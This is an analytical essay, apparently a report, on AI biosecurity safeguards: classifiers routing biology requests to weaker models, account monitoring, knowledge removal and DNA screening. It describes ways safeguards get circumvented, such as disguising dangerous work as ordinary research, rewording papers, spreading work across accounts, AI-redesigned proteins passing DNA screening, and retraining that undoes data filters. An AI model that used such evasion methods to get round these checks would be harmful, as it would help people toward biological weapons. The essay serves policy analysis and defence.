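A ratio of exactly 1 is an idealisation, because a careless novice might use an odd phrase or mention a goal that no vaccine laboratory would have. But attackers can choose their words, and Anthropic says sophisticated ones know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says users rarely ask a model outright for a weapon. He sees the danger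 in small pieces of specialised help that add up. The ratio is probably closest to 1 for the most capable attackers, because they know what an ordinary question looks like.

When the ratio is 1, the developer can only allow or block the whole class of questions. Let *L* be the expected harm from answering one attacker's question and *c* the cost of blocking one honest question. Blocking is worthwhile if

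*odds of harm × L > c*

At odds of 1 attacker to 1,000 researchers, this means blocking if answering an attacker (*L*) is more than 1,000 times as bad as turning away a researcher (*c*). The odds are the same for every question in the class, so the decision is too. Someone who thinks mainly about pandemics will set *L* very high and block, while someone who thinks mainly about the drugs and vaccines that researchers would finish sooner with the model's help will give more weight to *c*. A better classifier can't resolve this disagreement, although evidence from outside the question, such as who is asking, can change the odds.

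### How Fable 5 drew the line

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier models had classifiers only for a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that these were enough, because its models had become better at scientific work and it was concerned about well-funded groups doing dangerous research. It says the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

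Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all of the safeguards and all users, including the many who only wanted help with code or a letter. The share must have been far higher for biologists.

Users complained almost at once. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux, an anonymous biologist wrote that the launch safeguards stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and that a past interest in biology could plausibly lead to refusals of everything a user asked. This sounds exaggerated, but something like it could happen. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including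 its memory, files and search results. Text that the user didn't type can therefore cause a fallback to another model, and a user who switches back to Fable may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, also criticized the safeguards, calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to frustrate people with legitimate biology questions.

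The anonymous biologist's larger complaint was that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk without showing much public evidence of biological competence, and that this could provoke rules that hold back useful science. This complaint is harder to judge because the case that Fable 5 gives significant uplift rests largely on Anthropic's own assessments. The complaint about everyday questions held up well, because Anthropic set out to fix that problem.

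### The safety margin

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier, with a constitution rewritten to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the constitution to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

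Anthropic illustrates the change with a diagram that arranges biology requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier's boundary lies slightly inside the harmless side, so Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. These requests make up the safety margin.

A margin is necessary because classifiers make errors. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, with errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the developer wants to block every request that deserves 0.6 or more. Some of these will score only 0.5, so the developer has to start blocking there, which will also block some harmless requests that deserve as little as 0.4. If a better classifier has errors of at most 0.02, the developer can start blocking at 0.58 and still catch every request that deserves 0.6 or more. This blocks fewer harmless requests,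 because none that deserve less than 0.56 will be affected.

At launch the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's new classifier lets through many more requests to interpret test results, understand symptoms or explain a topic from a biology course, and gives clinicians more support. It still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where an honest researcher and an attacker are most likely to ask the same thing and the wording of a request doesn't help tell them apart.

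### What the 85% measures

Anthropic reported that the update reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its own testing. No outside group seems to have published a comparable count. If the new classifier still catches everything harmful or dual-use that the old one caught, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that the new rules treat as harmless. That would be a very high share, though it fits with Anthropic having deliberately made the old classifier far too broad.

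An 85% drop in requests sent to the weaker model doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful ones. Suppose the launch version sent 10,000 requests to the weaker model, 1,200 of them dual-use and 8,800 everyday questions. A new version would send 1,500 if it caught all 1,200 dual-use requests and wrongly flagged 300 everyday ones, but also if it caught only 700 dual-use requests and wrongly flagged 800 everyday ones. The announcement doesn't report the rate of missed requests, which would distinguish these cases. It says only that the classifier generally still triggers.

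Outsiders could easily check how often the classifiers flag routine questions by sending Fable ordinary biology questions and counting the fallbacks, because Anthropic's apps tell the user when the model switches. Testing for missed harmful requests is much harder, since it requires realistic dangerous questions and people qualified to judge the answers. The classifiers also complicate ordinary testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged questions never reached Fable 5. Anthropic's apps passed them to Opus 4.8, while the API, the programming interface that most evaluators used, returned a refusal. An evaluator who missed this could mistake the weaker model's answers, or the classifier's refusals, for Fable's own performance.

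"False positive" also has a narrower meaning here than a scientist might expect. Anthropic counts one only when a classifier fires on content that its rules don't restrict, so blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question, as the rules require, doesn't count. Anthropic could therefore report that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026, even while it advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. It is confident enough in these classifiers to charge for requests they block before the model has written anything, a policy it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

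### Changes since August

Anthropic has since released newer models with the same basic arrangement:

| Date (2026) | Model | Biology requests that fall back | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 at launch | Almost all | Opus 4.8 |
| August | Fable 5 after the update | Dual-use requests and a safety margin | Opus 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | A large fraction of dual-use requests, including drug design | Opus 5 |
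| September | Opus 5.5 | Dual-use requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Most biology research tasks | Opus 5 |

The Opus 5.5 row is the most significant change. Opus is Anthropic's tier below Fable, and Opus 5 had no biology fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. If each new generation of cheaper models crosses the same capability threshold, these restrictions will apply to more and more of the models researchers use, unless the rules become narrower.

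Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, does block less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 and about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but again both claims are its own. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests about as often as the updated Fable 5, the earlier reduction and the 40% reduction together would leave roughly 9% of the fallbacks at launch (0.15 × 0.6). This is a rough guide, because Anthropic ran the tests months apart on different models and perhaps on a different mix of requests.

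Most professional research is still blocked. Organisations doing this research can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which doesn't rely on the classifier to recognise an honest question by its wording.

### What fallback withholds

When a topic classifier falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing, the user still gets an answer and loses only what the stronger model, Fable, would have added. That loss covers every kind of help at once, including Fable's better memory for facts, better judgement about failed experiments and better experimental designs, without anyone having to list which facts are dangerous.

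Let *p₀* be a person's chance of success with ordinary resources, *p_w* the chance with the weaker model and *p_s* the chance with the stronger one. Fallback reduces the uplift from *p_s − p₀* to *p_w − p₀*, a reduction of *p_s − p_w*. Suppose someone must get past three technical obstacles in a row, and the chance at each is 30% alone, 40% with the weaker model and 60% with the stronger one (also invented figures). The chance of getting past all three is then 2.7% alone, 6.4% with the weaker model and 21.6% with the stronger one. The stronger model makes success eight times as likely as it is alone, and fallback reduces that to a little over twice as likely.

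An honest researcher with the same problem loses as much help as the attacker, because both sent the same text and got the same answer. Fallback still takes away less help than a refusal, which would put the researcher back at 2.7% if no other model were available. In the rule for when to block, fallback lowers *c*, the loss from blocking an honest question, so it makes sense to use it on a broader class of requests than a developer could reasonably refuse. But fallback also prevents less harm, because the attacker still gets the weaker model's help.

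The protection from fallback depends on how much weaker the fallback model is, and that gap can shrink as the fallback model improves. Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, so a person whose question fell back in November got a better answer than someone whose question fell back in June. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long, real-world tasks that could lead to risky new discoveries. The gap may be much smaller for a single question about a failed experiment, since models already outscored experts on written troubleshooting questions in 2025. Fallback probably limits a well-funded team attempting new research more than a novice who needs advice on cell culture.

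Fallback also does little about hazardous facts that the weaker model knows, so Anthropic relies on a second layer of safeguards for those. Fable's broad classifier limits how skilled the help can be by passing requests down to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own, narrower biology safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.8, and can refuse a request altogether. Programmers who use Fable through the API get a refusal at the first layer unless they have set up fallback themselves.

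### What removal would have to delete

Knowledge removal has the same problem, because a data filter has to keep or drop each document before anyone asks a question. A paper on keeping cells healthy would help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, so here too the developer can only keep or drop all papers of that kind.

Most troubleshooting advice isn't specific to a hazard. If a brewer's yeast stops growing, the brewer might check for contamination, a wrong temperature, old ingredients or a badly cleaned vessel. A scientist would start with a similar list for almost any struggling culture. Suppose an expert would suggest ten checks for a dangerous organism, of which eight apply to any culture and two are specific to that organism. Removing every document about the organism from the training data would remove only those two. To remove the other eight, a developer would have to filter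 out cell biology, microbiology, equipment manuals, much of food science and the advice that students give each other in online forums.

A developer who went that far would lose the ordinary uses that Anthropic has been restoring to Fable since August. Every user would lose them, whereas Anthropic can give verified organisations the same model with fewer restrictions. The loss would also be slow to reverse. Anthropic replaced its launch classifier in about two months, but a developer who had filtered out too much would need to train the model further on the missing text or start pretraining again.

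Researchers have barely tested whether knowledge removal can prevent this kind of help. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford tested whether a filtered model is worse at working out why an experiment failed. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding general biology text prevents most of the damage to harmless knowledge. That may even weaken filtering here, since the added text probably teaches the general technique that troubleshooting needs.

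Wallace and colleagues came closer by testing whether gpt-oss could find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The model did poorly, but there is little reason to credit the filter, since the model's biology scores were in line with its general ability. Wei, who describes mixed results from broader filtering at Anthropic, doesn't say whether the company tested troubleshooting.

The measurements of side effects are more informative. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical knowledge with much less damage to biology, its closest neighbour. This is encouraging for removing a subject while keeping a neighbouring one, but much less so for removing troubleshooting skill, which lies largely in the neighbouring subject that the method preserves.

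Deletable modules, as in GRAM, let a developer keep virology knowledge in the model for verified laboratories and delete it for other users, but deleting a module probably wouldn't remove help with laboratory technique. GRAM trains the virology module on virology papers and the rest of the network on general text, which is where most advice about failed cultures would be. With the module deleted, the model would predict virology papers less well but might still give a novice good advice on keeping cells alive. Roland and colleagues didn't test their models' advice, so this is a guess, and checking it would probably require a larger model than theirs.

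## What can a classifier learn about a user's purpose that knowledge removal cannot?

If two people send a model the same question about a failed experiment, the wording can't show which of them is an attacker. But a hosted service usually also has the rest of the conversation, perhaps months of earlier ones, and some information about the account and where it connects from. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether a dual-use request is harmful depends on who sends it and why, and objects that unlearning ignores both.

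The objection applies to every form of knowledge removal, because the vaccine researcher and the attacker get the same model with the same gaps. A host could keep two versions, one with virology and one without, but it would need other evidence to decide which users get each one.

### The signals on a hosted service

| Signal | What might raise suspicion | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the conversation | The user named a restricted project earlier | A classifier that reads the whole conversation |
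| Earlier sessions | Ordinary requests that add up to a restricted project | Account-level monitoring |
| Location and account data | A connection from a country the service doesn't cover, or an account that many people seem to share | Account-level monitoring |
| Attempts to conceal the work | A request to keep a description vague, or a disguised location | A classifier for the vague description, account-level monitoring for the location |
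| Verified affiliation | Work that doesn't match the user's declared research | An identity check before access, then account-level monitoring |

A classifier that handles one conversation at a time can use only what that conversation contains. Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, so they can connect a question about a dying culture with a project the user named ten messages earlier. They can't do this if the user named the project in a different session last week, unless the model's memory carries that information over.

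In account-level monitoring, software and sometimes people review what an account does over time, which helps detect long projects. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI and outside specialists concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained use of a model. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns over time as well as single dangerous questions. Like the classifiers, this monitoring is weaker against specialists, who ask fewer questions and so leave a shorter record.

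According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company's monitors block replies that look unsafe and start an automated review. Human reviewers step in when needed, and OpenAI can suspend the user's account. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor account behaviour in general.

The most useful signal may be a mismatch between what users say they do and what they ask for. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose monitoring for such mismatches in AI tools that design proteins, modelled on how banks look for money laundering. In their example, a user works with a sequence that resembles a viral protein. If the user has declared work on influenza vaccines, a reviewer would confirm the match and let the work continue. If the user has declared research on mitochondria, the energy-producing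 parts of cells, the same sequence would lead to closer review.

### How far a signal moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence can do. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to a bad actor are 1 to 10,000, and monitoring detects a signal that is 100 times likelier from a bad actor than from an honest user. Then

*odds after the signal = 1/10,000 × 100 = 1/100*

Imagine a service with a million honest accounts and 100 bad ones. The signal appears in 50 of the bad accounts and in 5,000, or 0.5%, of the honest ones. If a reviewer spends an hour on each, checking all 5,050 takes one person about two and a half years. That time is well spent if it stops even one serious attack. But if the service closed all 5,050 accounts automatically, 99% of the people it shut out would be innocent, and it would still miss the other 50 bad accounts.

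These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real starting odds. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. If only one account in a million belongs to a bad actor, the same signal raises the odds to 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer would have to read thousands of honest people's conversations to find one dangerous account.

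Two signals can do much more than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose bad actors are 100 times as likely as honest users to hide their location, and also 100 times as likely to use an anonymous email address. If the signals were independent, seeing both would raise the odds that a user is a bad actor from 1 in 10,000 to even. But honest users who hide their location often want an anonymous address too. If 90% of the bad actors who hide their location have one, and so do 60% of the honest users who hide theirs, the second signal multiplies the odds by only 1.5, bringing them to about 1 in 67.

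The rule for blocking a question, which weighs the odds of misuse times the harm against the burden on an honest user, also applies to each action a provider might take on an account. Closer logging is a small burden on an honest user, having a stranger read their conversations is a larger one, and losing the account in the middle of a project is larger still. Odds of 1 in 100 can therefore justify a review without justifying a ban. Feldman and colleagues would let software add up the signals until they pass a threshold, but would require a person to decide before anyone loses access.

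### Anthropic's five biological cases

The most detailed public evidence on these signals comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in biology in which users had got around the company's regional restrictions and often obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

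In the first case, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus, work that could lead to better vaccines or a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute. Partly because of that affiliation, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

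Some of the work continued after the bans. Claude helped edit the project's research papers, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function instead of gains. A classifier given only that text had less evidence, but investigators who knew the project's history could recognise the project.

In the second case, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this work to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers limited the help by recognising the subject, without needing to identify the researcher's purpose.

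The classifiers let through most of the work in the other three cases. One account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the application was about weakening a virus, though the findings could also help someone who wanted to strengthen one. The other two cases involved researchers working on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic says its classifier let them continue by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

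Anthropic closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could enforce without deciding what the research was for. Its other concerns included links to state research programmes. One researcher also asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The request was visible in the conversation, but laboratories also describe unpublished work vaguely for ordinary reasons.

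Removing virology from Claude would have affected these projects unevenly. A filter could have reduced Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature, which the bird flu researcher used. But the researcher also used Claude to analyse data, plan studies and edit text, and these abilities don't depend much on virology.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described these as 35 efforts with potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential. A link to such an institution is a stronger signal than most of what a provider can see, yet most of the research it picked out was ordinary. Anthropic doesn't say how many of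 the 35 efforts were dual-use or how many accounts it searched, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from its figures.

A user's purpose may not reveal the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could answer every question about their intentions honestly without revealing that the work was for weapons, so their affiliation would be better evidence than anything they wrote.

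Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for dual-use biology, and that a provider also needs information about users' accounts and institutions and must store some user data. The cases support this, though Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and outsiders can't check them while the names are secret. The company also benefits if governments and customers accept closer vetting. The finding that its classifiers allowed three of the five cases is more convincing because it is unflattering to the company.

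### False purposes and borrowed accounts

Wybitul points out that models and classifiers get most of their information about context from the user, who can make it up. If attackers say they are developing a vaccine as often as vaccine researchers do, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish the two groups.

A verified identity is harder to fake than a stated purpose. Wybitul suggests an ordinary identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, for moderately sensitive subjects and a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive ones. OpenAI already gives different users different limits on the same model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved organisations can use, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology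 knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%.

Verifying who somebody is may not reveal what they intend. The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, at least some of them in established institutions. Feldman and colleagues propose that a researcher's institution vouch for them and lose its own standing if they misuse a tool. This gives an honest university reason to be careful, but a military institute that wanted the research done would vouch for the researcher. To address this, they would have the provider choose which institutions to trust and check government lists of excluded people and organisations.

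Monitoring also examines accounts, and an account may not correspond to one person. The reseller's account mixed the work of more than a dozen customers, so its history did not describe any one of them. A team can also spread one project over several accounts or sessions that each look routine, as Anthropic found developers of conventional weapons doing. In a related case, a buyer for Russian customers used Claude to find goods with military uses, and the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed ordinary.

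Bans may not last long either. After Anthropic closed the accounts in the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform's operator was back within days. Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers share lists of people they have excluded, as banks share information about suspicious customers. Shared lists would make it harder for a banned user to move to a competitor, but they would also spread one company's mistakes to all the others. If monitoring flags 100 innocent people for every bad actor, as in the invented example, careful review before adding a name to the list matters a lot.

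### Privacy and scientists abroad

A provider can't look for patterns in conversations it hasn't kept. Some customers use services that store nothing, often for good reasons such as protecting patient records or trade secrets, and the platform in the first case reached Claude partly through such a service. Demand for privacy is strong enough that Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention, along with price and safeguards, as a subject of customer feedback that the new model is meant to address.

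Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Scientists have particular reason to worry because their conversations may contain unpublished ideas. Anthropic says researchers inadvertently tell Claude secrets that are valuable for defence, and that what it sees could help governments and, in the most extreme cases, the police. If the monitoring flags an honest scientist by mistake, a company's investigators could read their unpublished research and perhaps pass it on.

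The burden is heaviest for researchers in countries where a service isn't available. Anyone there who wants to use it has to hide their location, whether they study crop diseases or weapons, so a hidden location is very weak evidence of purpose in those countries. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, still told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that it is imperative to deny researchers in Russia, China and North Korea access to such capable models because those countries continue to develop prohibited biological weapons.

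Weber argues for refusal based on a user's country rather than a judgment of the individual, because a state that runs a weapons programme could use an honest scientist's results, as Biopreparat did. This also denies the tool to scientists doing ordinary research, and Anthropic's 30-day search suggests that they are the majority. Some of them may move to models that nobody monitors.

Verification can also exclude honest people in countries that a service does cover. Wybitul notes that some of these countries don't have the certificates a provider might ask for, and proposes manual approval for researchers there. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But as with Fable's fallbacks at launch, the average doesn't show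 how much of the burden falls on biologists.

### Signals outside the hosted service

Wybitul also sketches a way to make access to a model's stored knowledge depend on a check of the user. A developer would put virology knowledge in a separate module, much as GRAM does, and train the model to switch that module on whenever it needed the knowledge. A program outside the model would detect the switch and check whether the user had permission. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the virology knowledge. Nobody has tested the idea, and it depends on nearly all of the useful knowledge ending up in the module.

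Learning a user's purpose also depends on the developer running the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't verify the user, review their conversations, or notice that their questions have changed. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, warns that open models capable of generating new biological agents make monitoring and detection harder. Even a provider that monitors its hosted model may see only part of a project. One of the weapons researchers in Anthropic's report ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

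Suppliers of laboratory materials can have evidence of a user's purpose when the AI developer doesn't. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks in response to Anthropic's cases argues that specialised biology models, which cost far less to build than the leading chatbots, matter more for designing viruses. Whatever model someone uses, they still have to make the virus. Most of the supplies, such as cells and enzymes, are in routine use worldwide, so orders for them don't indicate what the project is. Synthetic DNA is the exception, because an order can identify a particular type of virus. A company that screens its DNA orders can therefore find evidence of a customer's purpose without knowing which AI model, if any, helped with the design.

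## What happens when the hazard is new and on no list?

A company that screens DNA orders compares each one with sequences already identified as dangerous. Topic classifiers and knowledge removal similarly require someone to write rules or label documents in advance, and nobody can do that in any detail for a hazard that doesn't exist yet.

The biology classifier on Fable 5 restricts subjects such as virology and toxicology. Because it learned from many examples, it can often recognise a restricted subject even when a request mentions something that was not in them. A new hazard may therefore trigger it if the conversation resembles work that the rules already restrict.

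A data filter is less able to generalise to new hazards. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' can remove much of what people have written about known hazards, but there are no documents about a hazard that nobody has made. A model that helped design one would draw on ordinary genetics and protein chemistry, which a developer can't filter out without losing most of the model's knowledge of biology.

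### Naming the agent or naming the function

A rule can list dangerous agents by name, as the United States does with its "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess. A rule can also describe a dangerous effect, whatever the organism. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council identified seven kinds of experiment that deserve review, including making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs.

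A list is easy to apply, because two people will nearly always agree on whether a document names a listed agent. But it misses an unlisted relative that acquires a dangerous property, and it flags harmless text, such as a history of smallpox vaccination.

A rule about function covers agents that nobody thought to list. A request to make an obscure virus harder to treat would break the rule even if the virus had never worried anyone. But applying the rule requires knowing what a change does. Biologists often can't predict whether a change will make a virus more or less dangerous until they test it, and a classifier that reads a description of the change can't predict this any better. The description may also be misleading. In Anthropic's mosquito-borne virus case, the later papers presented the changes mainly as losses of function.

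Functional rules also restrict a lot of legitimate work. Drug developers study how a pathogen could become resistant because they want a drug that will keep working.

| Rule | Listed virus, unchanged | Unlisted virus made harder to treat | New design with unknown effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of agents | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rule about function | Catches it only if a harmful effect comes up | Catches it if the aim is clear | Misses it |
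| Restriction on a whole subject | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the work looks like that subject |

Fable's broad biology classifier is closest to the last row. It covers some hazards that nobody has foreseen because it restricts the kind of research that might produce them, but this also restricts researchers who do that work for good reasons. A data filter could also follow any of the three rules. No published experiment seems to compare a list of agents with a functional rule in the same model, so the table is based on how the rules work rather than on measurements.

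### What DNA screening missed

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 measured what DNA screening can miss when it matches against known hazards. A team led by Microsoft researchers took 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants on a computer. A protein's function depends largely on its folded shape, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes. The team tested whether screening software would still recognise a protein after its sequence had changed.

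In tests, four screening programs of the kind that DNA suppliers use recognised the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Similarly, a plagiarism checker that looks for copied sentences can miss an essay that someone has rewritten in their own words.

Before publishing, the team worked with screening companies and biosecurity organisations to patch the software. The patched version caught about 97% of the variants that the team thought most likely to work like the originals. The team also put the sensitive data under controlled access instead of publishing it. These results all come from computer predictions, and the team did not make the proteins, so we don't know how many of the variants the software missed would have been dangerous.

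Suppliers could fix the gap because they run the software themselves and can update it, much as the developer of a hosted model can update a classifier. But they could do so only after someone had found the gap and worked out what the software should look for.

General-purpose models can also attempt part of this design work. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 designed workable DNA that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic's threshold for even a low level of concern is all 10, and the company cautions that scores on this test may not translate into success in a real laboratory.

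### Anthropic's judgments on new weapons

Anthropic's thresholds separate known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2), so they separate the hazards a developer can describe in advance from those it can't. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the new threshold among the changes to its policy.

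The new wording matters for Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On a plain reading, the model would have met the old wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A model could make a team that already has experts much more likely to succeed without replacing any of them.

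Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had with earlier models, although it says full confidence about that threshold is hard to reach too. It called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for previous models. To test for CB-2 without creating anything dangerous, it used harmless design problems that require some of the same skills.

In one test, Mythos 5 received RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5 averaged better than three-quarters of these people on its best designs and better than 90% of them on prediction. One attempt beat the best human designer. When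 Anthropic gave the model scored reports from earlier attempts and more time, it improved on nearly every measure, and a real design project also needs this kind of improvement.

Another test used the shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model had to judge which of 1,000 altered shells would assemble properly, without seeing any measured results. Mythos 5 did better than every other Claude model tested. Some versions of the test supplied training data from a different type of the same virus. That data made the other models worse, but Mythos 5 performed about as well with it as without it. Anthropic takes this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

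Nobody had published the sequences in either test, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A virology filter would probably lower the RNA score only a little, because the model had no information about where the sequences came from and had to find the pattern in the data. It might lower the shell score more, because published knowledge of the virus helps on that test.

Anthropic considered the result of a planning exercise its strongest evidence for CB-2. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

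Six teams is a small sample. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure what the generalists could have done without it, and the time savings are the graders' guess. Still, CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a specialist's knowledge, and having a specialist on the team made no visible difference in this exercise.

Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold mainly because of weaknesses in its ideas and judgment. It was good at combining and extending published work, but it rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. It also tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing flaws in it. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic scenarios. All five chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

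The chemistry results were similar. The model struggled to go beyond the published literature on threats without special prompting. Some of the plans used substances that are not on the control schedules, so a plan can fall outside a list without using a newly invented substance. Those plans looked plausible on paper but ran into physical and scaling problems that the model couldn't solve. Anthropic could not make and test any of the biological designs, so the evidence on both sides comes from expert opinion and computer scores.

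This uncertainty is why Anthropic gave Fable 5 its broad biology classifiers. The company also thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing its weights, in which case the classifiers would not help.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2 involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of specialists. The model still tended to overrate the novelty of its small variations on existing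 work.

The blogger thezvi quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a strong objection, because Anthropic set numerical marks for "notable" performance on some of its tests, and Mythos 5 passed several of them in June without crossing the threshold. The final decision is a judgment that outsiders can't reproduce from the scores.

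### Models trained on genetic and protein sequences

Much of the design of new proteins and viruses happens in smaller, specialised models. DNA is a string built from four chemical letters, and a protein is a string built from twenty standard components. A model can learn from these strings by predicting missing parts, much as a language model learns from text, and it picks up patterns such as which changes a protein can tolerate. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so the main safeguard has been data filtering.

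The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. The training data for the open version of ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and only slightly worse on other proteins. Both filters rely on a catalogue of which virus each sequence comes from, so they are lists of agents, although very long ones.

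*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports two results that cast doubt on how much such a filter removes. Both come from BioRiskEval, a set of tests for models of this kind. After less than an hour of retraining on related viruses, using one chip, a version of Evo 2 could predict the excluded kind of virus about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. Even without retraining, simple probes of the model's internal numbers could predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model.

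The second finding doesn't show that Evo 2 was as capable as it would have been without the filter, because the unfiltered model it matched was a version of ESM-2, an older protein model that does relatively badly on viral proteins. Wei and colleagues add that Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real measurements, where 1 would be perfect, and that this is far too low for reliable misuse.

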